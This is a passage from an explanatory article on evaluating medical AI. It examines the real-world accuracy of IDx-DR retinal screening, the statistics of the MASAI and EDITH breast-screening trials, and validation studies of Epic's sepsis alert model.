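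In the October 2026 study, the software missed none of the 25 cases, but because there were so few, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 86% to 100%. Fifteen patients whom the software cleared lacked a complete reference examination. If all 15 had needed referral, sensitivity would have been 62.5%. Specificity was only about 75%, so roughly nine in ten flags were wrong. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found that sensitivity at a public health centre in India was 79% for cases needing referral, but just 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina.

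*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a September 2026 study from an outpatient clinic in Liberia, had much better results, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 99.7%. Its precision was 71%, about the same as in IDx-DR's trial, although the published rates imply that just under 1% of patients had the disease.

Unreadable images are often more common in clinical use than in the 2017 trial, where they made up 4%. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports shares of 3% to 24%. In one study, the software rejected 36% of images as unreadable, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The software also judged 41% referable, compared with the ophthalmologist's 24%, which raised referrals by 72%. A clinic that refers every patient with an unreadable image could fill its specialists' appointments with those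 patients alone.

### Whether patients reach the specialist

A correct referral doesn't help a patient who doesn't follow it up. In the Indian study, only nine of the 64 people referred saw an ophthalmologist. In *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* (2025), the researchers could find out what happened to only 25 of the 79 people referred after an optometrist's assessment. Some of the others may have followed up their referrals without the researchers knowing.

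AI screening seems to increase follow-up attendance, mainly because patients get their results during the visit. A trial in Rwanda found that 51.5% of referred patients attended follow-up after AI screening, compared with 39.6% without it. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis, found the same pattern across several studies and attributes it to the instant results.

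The effect is large enough to outweigh a considerable difference in accuracy. If people with the disease attend at the same rate as everyone else referred, a system with IDx-DR's sensitivity and Rwanda's higher attendance would bring 45% of cases to a specialist, compared with 39.6% for a perfect reader with the lower attendance. The FDA's accuracy goals did not cover attendance, and probably could not have, because attendance depends on the clinic, the distance and the cost as much as on the software.

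### Goals for other software

Later developers set different goals from IDx-DR's. For AEYE-DS, which does the same job, Innolitics lists a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. If the goals are treated as minimum rates and 10% of patients have the disease, IDx-DR's higher pair would allow 15 missed cases and about 158 needless referrals per 1,000 patients. AEYE-DS's goals would allow 18 missed cases and 117 needless referrals, or three more missed cases and about 40 fewer needless referrals.

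AEYE-DS reached 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity in its main results, but in one analysis its specificity was slightly below the goal. The FDA cleared it in November 2022. According to Innolitics, the clearance documents state that the shortfall "does not involve any risks" because sensitivity was high. That fits the FDA's relaxed view of needless referrals, but also suggests that the specificity goal was not a firm minimum. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on AEYE-DS in three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

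Radiology triage software has a safer role than IDx-DR because a radiologist still reads every scan. The software checks new images for emergencies and alerts a specialist if it finds one. The FDA authorised the first such program, from Viz.AI, two months before IDx-DR, on the understanding that it removes no cases from the reading queue (Innolitics reproduces the decision). If the software misses an emergency, the radiologist reads that scan in its normal turn, but a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may not be examined again for a year or more.

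Developers of triage software have commonly set goals of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, higher than the 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity that IDx-DR had to beat. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that BriefCase, which checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 X-rays, with the lower bounds of both confidence intervals above 88%. In that test, 22% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. In a hospital where only 1% did, about nine in ten alerts would be false, and each one would pull a radiologist away from another patient's scan.

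### Measuring accuracy after deployment

IDx-DR's trial was more rigorous than the testing of most later devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. IDx-DR's trial measured the system's agreement with expert graders and did not test whether fewer people went blind.

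The FDA gave IDx-DR a single authorisation for general use, whereas Utah waived medical rules to let AI renew prescriptions in stages. The FDA set conditions on training, labelling and software changes, but did not require IDx to keep measuring sensitivity and specificity in clinics. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that many AI devices are tested on old data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and companies how they detect and respond to declines in performance. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) raised monitoring again for devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists AI among the agency's priorities for new guidance.

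The most concrete step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical equipment. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November, according to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), and ECRI (2026) confirmed it on 3 December. ECRI will follow AI devices in volunteer hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, and that hospital recruitment runs until March 2027.

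For a system like IDx-DR, the difficult part will be finding missed cases, because the patients it clears are told they don't need to see a specialist and nobody routinely re-examines them. At a base rate of 10% and the trial's accuracy, about 15 of every 1,000 cleared patients have the disease. To check whether that rate has doubled, ECRI would need specialists to examine a random sample of many hundreds of cleared patients.

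## AI triage compared with two doctors in breast screening

IDx-DR had to beat fixed pass marks. An institution can instead measure how well its current practice works and require a new method to be not much worse. Researchers in Sweden did this in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, which tested whether AI could let one radiologist read most mammograms instead of the usual two. The non-inferiority margin, which is the most by which a new method can be worse and still pass, allowed up to 20% more cancers to be diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI-supported method passed narrowly, and Britain is running a much larger trial before it decides whether to adopt the method.

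### One reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the program Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader.

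The cut-off between scores of 9 and 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. If Transpara gave a mammogram with cancer a score of 4, one radiologist still read it and could find the cancer. The trial measured the accuracy of the software and radiologists together, which can be higher or lower than that of the software alone.

The results came out in three papers. The first, from 2023, was a safety check on 80,033 women. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. The second paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered everyone in the trial. The third, *Interval cancer, sensitivity,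 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
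| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives (recalls minus cancers). The share of recalls that found cancer rose from 26% to 30%. The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

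### The test and its margin

An ordinary trial is designed to detect a difference between two methods. Failure to detect one is poor evidence that the methods are equally good, because a small enough trial will rarely detect any difference. In a non-inferiority trial, the burden of proof is on the new method, as it was in IDx-DR's trial, so the data have to rule out that the new method is worse by the margin or more.

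MASAI's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.88. An approximate 95% interval for a ratio of two rare events depends almost entirely on the number of events:

0.88 × e^(±1.96√(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

The method passed because the whole interval lay below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data.

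The control group's rate implies 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so a 20% margin allows about 35 more. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to 32 more, and the best estimate is 21 fewer. The investigators set the margin in their protocol, but the trial's published summaries don't include a reason for choosing 20%. One way to judge the margin is to compare the extra cancers it allows with the readings saved. The AI method saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, so at the limit of the margin the health service would accept one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. That seems a lot to accept if the only benefit is saving radiologists' time, but less so if the method also finds other cancers earlier.

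The result was close. By the formula above, AI-supported reading would still have passed with 83 interval cancers but failed with 84. The result was close mainly because interval cancers are rare, and it doesn't mean that the method is barely acceptable. Even if AI-supported reading were exactly as good as double reading, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of passing at this margin. A 90% chance would have required about 360,000 women in each group.

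The trial also did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although some coverage suggested it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but 12% is the best estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

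### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

A trial could have finished years earlier by using the number of cancers found at screening as its main outcome, but a method can find more cancers overall and still do more harm through its misses. Suppose a method finds 100 extra slow-growing tumours that would have been just as treatable at the next screening, and misses 20 fast-growing ones that two radiologists would have caught. Its detection rate goes up, but 20 women are worse off. Those 20 cancers are likely to grow large enough to cause symptoms before the next appointment, and so be counted as interval cancers.

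Interval cancers are also easier to count fairly, because they are discovered whatever the radiologist decided. Screening finds a tumour only if a radiologist recalls the woman, so the detection rate depends on the readers the trial is testing.

Interval cancer rates make a worse method look closer to the current one than it is, because the rates in both groups include cancers that no reader could have caught. These cancers began after the screening or could not be seen on the mammogram. If they made up half of the 176 interval cancers per 100,000, then the 35 extra cancers that the margin allowed would be a 40% rise in the number of visible cancers that readers missed.

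### What stored mammograms could not settle

Before MASAI, researchers had mostly tested AI on old mammograms whose outcomes they already knew, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues did this in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), running an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later developed interval cancers. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the system had marked the right place.

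A study like this can identify missed cancers that the software would have flagged, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the flag. On stored mammograms from Norway, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 45% of the women who later had interval cancers a score of 10. Acting on every such score might have reduced interval cancers by nearly half, whereas MASAI's best estimate is a reduction of 12%. A likely reason is that most high scores are false alarms. If a tenth of women score 10, and Transpara ranks Swedish cancers as it did Norwegian ones, only about one in 16 of those women has cancer. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of these flags, and will dismiss some cancers too.

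Old records also can't show whether the AI was right about a woman the original radiologists did not recall, unless a cancer later appeared. If she had a small tumour that was never found, she counts as healthy and the AI's flag counts as a false positive.

A threshold set on stored mammograms may also need to change when the system runs on new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, and the system found more cancers than the first of the two human readers. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the new images differed from the stored ones.

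### Human performance as the standard

Comparing a system with current practice avoids several problems of fixed goals. Both groups in MASAI had the same base rate, follow-up and reference standard, so a flaw in any of these affected both. A fixed sensitivity goal would have been hard to define. The first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% in the Google study, compared with 73.8% for MASAI's control group. This is partly because one reader usually catches fewer cancers than two, but also because the British researchers followed women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear and count as misses.

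It matters which humans an AI is compared with and how far it may fall short of them. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), written for women in the British trial, says that tests found the AI "as accurate at finding cancer in a mammogram as a human expert". This is weaker than it may sound to someone deciding whether to take part, because two experts read each mammogram in ordinary screening. Google's system had to come within 5% of the first reader, which for specificity allowed roughly 50 extra false positives per 1,000 women. It produced about nine extra. In practice, a second opinion would have stopped some of those from becoming recalls.

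A system that is nearly as good as current practice can still miss many cancers. In MASAI's control group, double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers that appeared by the end of follow-up. Losses within the accepted margin can also accumulate. If a health service replaces its method three times, and each new method leads to 20% more interval cancers than the one before, interval cancers rise by 73% in total, even though every replacement passed its test. Later systems should therefore be compared with the original double reading where possible.

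Doctors' unaided performance, the standard AI is compared with, may decline once they work with AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterward when working without it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. But radiologists who read 44% fewer mammograms will get less practice, and AI triage could then match them more easily in a future trial.

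### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that she didn't need. According to Sánchez, none of MASAI's three analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

The published counts give some reason for concern about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. AI-supported reading found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance could account for part of the difference of 65. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have appeared after follow-up ended, or never. The AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis,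 because each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success when sensitivity is calculated.

Defenders point out that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, or still confined to where they started, a type that carries more risk of overdiagnosis. About half of these were high-grade, the type most likely to become dangerous, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

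This is only partly convincing, because early detection should find small tumours that have not spread, but harmless tumours would look much the same. The interval cancers are somewhat better evidence. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without. They counted 38 interval cancers larger than two centimetres with AI and 48 without. Both differences favour AI but are small enough to be due to chance. The next screening round would be more informative, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

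### Other countries, products and readers

MASAI tested one company's software in one part of Sweden. Swedish women are invited for screening every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, while British women are invited every three. A longer gap gives missed tumours more time to grow and raises the number of interval cancers, so the same 20% margin would allow a larger increase. For example, if Britain has 300 interval cancers per 100,000 women, the margin would allow 60 more.

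Studies in Germany and Denmark found similar gains in detection. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the German study of 463,094 women had a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with about the same recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomised, so the women or the radiologists may have differed in other ways. The findings make it less likely that MASAI's higher detection rate was specific to Sweden or to Transpara. They are weaker evidence about interval cancers, the outcome to which MASAI's margin applied.

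MASAI's radiologists were also fairly experienced, and less experienced readers may do worse when they read alone. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, misleading AI suggestions worsened the readings of every group, especially the least experienced. A program that plans to use AI because it is short of radiologists may well have to rely on newer ones.

### Software that changes after the trial

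The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the final results came out in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its maker has since released version 2.1. Hospitals that buy Transpara because of MASAI may be using a version the trial didn't test.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the old and new versions of the model on stored Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers left to a single reader would fall by about half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. The two versions gave a score of 10 to nearly the same share of interval cancers, 44.5% and 45.0%.

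This suggests the update did no harm and probably helped. But the comparison is fair only if both versions give a 10 to about the same share of healthy women, since a program can catch more cancers by scoring everyone higher. The comparison also has the main limitation of all stored-image studies, which is that no radiologist responded to the new scores.

A reasonable rule for updates would be to run each new version on a fixed set of old mammograms with known outcomes, check that it sends a similar share of women to two readers, and then monitor recalls and interval cancers once it is in use. The old mammograms can reveal a version that is clearly worse, though they can't prove that a version is safe. Requiring a new trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical because each version would be obsolete before its results arrived.

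### Britain's decision to run its own trial

Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services may consider introducing AI-supported screening. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark had already introduced it, largely because they were short of staff.

Britain has been more cautious. The UK National Screening Committee, which recommends major changes to screening, commissioned a review of the evidence and reported in *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) that humans were still better than the technology at spotting possible cancers. *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) said that new research was likely to change the committee's position, and invited researchers to study how medical staff would interact with AI. *UK National Screening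 Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* explains that sensitivity alone is "not sufficiently informative" and that the committee also wants to know which kinds of cancer the AI finds and how many interval cancers follow.

The resulting trial is EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that it began recruiting in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, with £11 million of public money and software from four companies. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the NHS will change its procedures only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

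The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), says about 660,000 women will take part unless they opt out. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three methods: two human readers, one human reader followed by AI, or AI triage much like MASAI's. Each centre is randomly assigned one company's product, which answers the objection about testing only one vendor. If the AI can't read a mammogram, for instance because of breast implants, two people read it and the woman still counts in her assigned group. IDx-DR's main results excluded cases the AI couldn't read.

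EDITH has two main outcomes, both available sooner than interval cancers:

- **Cancers detected.** The researchers would consider one extra cancer per 1,000 women meaningful, a figure they took from MASAI.
- **Recalls.** AI may lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. Unlike MASAI's 20%, this margin has a published origin, since the researchers agreed it in consultation with representatives of patients and the public.

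With about 2.1 million British women screened each year, a limit of two extra recalls per 1,000 would allow about 4,200 more women to be called back. The limit counts recalls that find cancer as well as needless ones, so if AI finds one more cancer per 1,000, only one extra needless recall per 1,000 is allowed. MASAI would have failed this test because it had 1.5 extra recalls per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.2, which extends above the limit. Yet almost all of the extra recalls were of women who had cancer. A limit on needless recalls alone would not have penalised a system for finding more cancers.

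Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of EDITH's two leaders, has said the researchers want to avoid both needless recalls and the overdiagnosis of mild disease. The first results will cover recalls but provide little evidence about overdiagnosis. The researchers will count interval cancers, and the cancers found at the next screening, only after about three years of follow-up. Since enrolment is due to run until November 2028, those figures cannot be complete before late 2031, and the government may have to decide without them whether to adopt AI.

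## Sepsis alerts at the vendor and at the hospital

Britain is testing AI-supported breast screening before deciding whether to adopt it, but American hospitals adopted sepsis-warning software with much less evidence. In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. The most widely used warning system comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

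### A score every fifteen minutes

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses a patient's health record, including laboratory results and medication, to estimate their risk of developing sepsis. It gives a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's cut-off, doctors and nurses get an alert. The aim is to start treatment sooner, because each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

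Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals could adopt it easily because it came with records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Karandeep Singh, who chaired a University of Michigan committee on machine learning, found his health system had licensed the model but nobody independent had checked its accuracy.

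Each hospital chose its own cut-off. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and that Michigan's operations committee picked 6. CAP Today described another hospital where staff considered the same cut-off and expected a precision of about 30%. Neither hospital seems to have published a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms.

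### The Michigan results

The 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. At a cut-off of 6, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The system flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its precision was 12%. Among patients without an alert, 5.4% developed sepsis, so patients with an alert were about twice as likely to develop it. The system interrupted the care of 18% of patients to provide this weak signal.

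The figure that drew the most attention was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counted as half. Epic's information for customers gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, while Michigan measured 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.64. When news reports said the model was right "63% of the time", the figure therefore referred to pairs of patients. At a cut-off of 6, the model classified 80% of individual patients correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

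The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics within three hours of developing sepsis. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had received them in time, according to Healthcare Innovation, which leaves about 680 who had not. The model therefore flagged 21% of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors treated late or not at all. Staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient.

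Epic used the same 183 patients to defend the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the model would probably have identified 183 people "who otherwise might have been missed". That is more than one patient every two days over the ten and a half months of the study. It is a real benefit if the alerts would have come early enough to change the treatment, but the count doesn't establish that.

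### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan researchers had used different reference standards. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

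The timing of the scores matters even more than the definition. Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
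| Only those before doctors ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model beats Epic's own figures in the first row and is no better than guessing in the last. In 85% of sepsis cases, before the patient formally met the criteria, doctors had already ordered something that suggested they suspected sepsis. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment, and an alert at that point would give the doctor no new information.

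The bottom row may understate how well Epic's model performs. The row's most common cutoff event was an order for a lactate test, which a doctor may place out of concern without having recognised sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the area was 0.55. Patients with sepsis also typically met the criteria about five hours after arrival, while other patients seem to have had their whole stay to reach a high score, which would lower the area. Still, 0.55 is poor, and a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders did about as well as Epic's when both used scores from before the criteria were met.

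The model's performance also varied with the kind of patients a hospital treated. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A higher rate of sepsis alone would not have lowered the area under the curve, so the drop came from differences in the kind of patient. The researchers' explanation was that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. They suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good warning.

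No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. The change from 0.62 to 0.87 at one hospital suggests that timing alone could explain the gap.

### Whether a different cut-off would have helped

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It said that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, and that each health system should tune its cut-off before using the model.

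The reply is partly right, because a specialist team whose job is to check alerts can tolerate more false ones than a nurse with six other patients. But a cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and it was the one Michigan used. The reply also doesn't address the low area under the curve, which measures performance across all possible cut-offs.

The reply also addresses only one of the model's two problems, since a higher cut-off would add to the 1,709 missed patients and a lower one would raise the share of patients who trigger alerts above 18%. EHRIntelligence reported that researchers who tried higher cut-offs got fewer false positives, but detected sepsis later and missed more cases than they considered acceptable. With cut-offs from 8 to 10, between 15% and 21.5% of patients with confirmed sepsis never reached the required score.

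### Early and late alerts in Houston

Two county emergency departments in Houston switched the original model on in December 2022, again with a cut-off of 6. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, analysed all 145,885 adult encounters there in 2023. Staff received alerts in 7,183 of them. There were 5,433 encounters with sepsis, and the share that the model "caught" depends on when an alert has to arrive to count:

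| Alerts counted as successes | Sepsis encounters | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| At any time during the stay | 2,253 of 5,433 | 41% |
| At any time before sepsis began | about 1,127 of 5,433 | 21% |
| In the six hours before sepsis began | 550 of 3,730 | 14.7% |
| The same, with all sepsis encounters included | 550 of 5,433 | 10% |

The published figure for the six-hour window is 14.7%. Its denominator leaves out 1,703 encounters in which an alert appeared at some other time, and the study counts those alerts as false positives. Of all sepsis patients, 10% had a warning in the six hours beforehand. Precision also falls, from 31% for the whole stay to just under 8% for the six-hour window.

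The window is also an imperfect test, because a warning eight hours ahead counts as a failure even though it could be more useful than one ten minutes ahead. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A hospital manager who saw only the 41% would think far too well of the system as an early warning.

### How many alerts staff can handle

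Hospitals often set the cut-off based on how much work it creates. At Michigan, 6,971 patients had alerts, or about 22 a day, of whom between two and three had sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each patient, the checks would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes a day, or 83 minutes per sepsis case found.

That assumes one check per patient, after the first alert. By Michigan's counts, this means about eight checks per case, although Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for the same approach. But the score changes every 15 minutes, and a patient who was fine in the morning may not be by the evening. If staff rechecked patients each time the score passed 6, and wanted to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, or about 18 hours of work at ten minutes per check.

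The rule that sets a cut-off by weighing missed cases against needless checks doesn't account for how many staff are on duty. Suppose a missed case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as a needless check. Under the rule, staff should then check anyone whose risk is above about 2%. Michigan's patients without alerts had an average risk of 5.4%, so by this reasoning staff should have checked most of them too. But a team with time for only ten patients a day has to raise the cut-off until about ten a day pass it, however harmful the missed cases are.

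*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* studied an earlier emergency department alert. At the cut-off the alert's developers had chosen, it reports a sensitivity of 76.4% and a median of 9.6 false alerts a day, or about 16 for each true one. A slightly lower cut-off would have raised sensitivity to 79% and false alerts to 11.2 a day. Judging by the published rates, each extra case detected would have added more than 70 false alerts. The average number of false alerts per case therefore greatly understates the extra work created by lowering the cut-off.

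False alerts also make staff less attentive to true ones, which clinicians call alert fatigue. The hospital in CAP Today tracked response times and estimated that staff responded to 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes. If staff respond to 55% of alerts in that time and can't tell true alerts from false ones, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases leads to a prompt response in only 33% of them.

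Earlier work that Kamran and colleagues cite suggested 60% precision as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. That is very strict for an alert that only prompts someone to look at a patient, and no published test of Epic's model comes close to it at a cut-off that catches most cases. Lower precision could be acceptable if a separate team does a quick check, but it would be much harder to accept if each alert led straight to antibiotics.

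### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the original's single weighted formula with a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The study compared the health systems using, for each one, the cut-off that gave the model a sensitivity of 60%.

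| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

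This time the results supported Epic's reported areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site on the same patients, for whom the old version's area ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance fell slightly when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with areas between 0.80 and 0.90.

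The cut-offs are the best evidence for Epic's argument about local tuning. A score of 14 at Michigan and a score of 37 at Emory gave the same sensitivity, so a hospital that used another's cut-off could miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The researchers think the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth because more of their patients arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that starts on a ward. That fits the nine-hospital study, though four health systems are too few to be sure.

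The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Patients that ill on arrival are likely to have a doctor's attention anyway, so missing them matters less, but it still limits how much of the problem the software can solve.

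### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients as they come in, and the hospital stores the scores without showing them to staff. This tests the model on the missing entries and late results of a working hospital without letting its errors harm patients. Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check similarly had no consequences for applicants.

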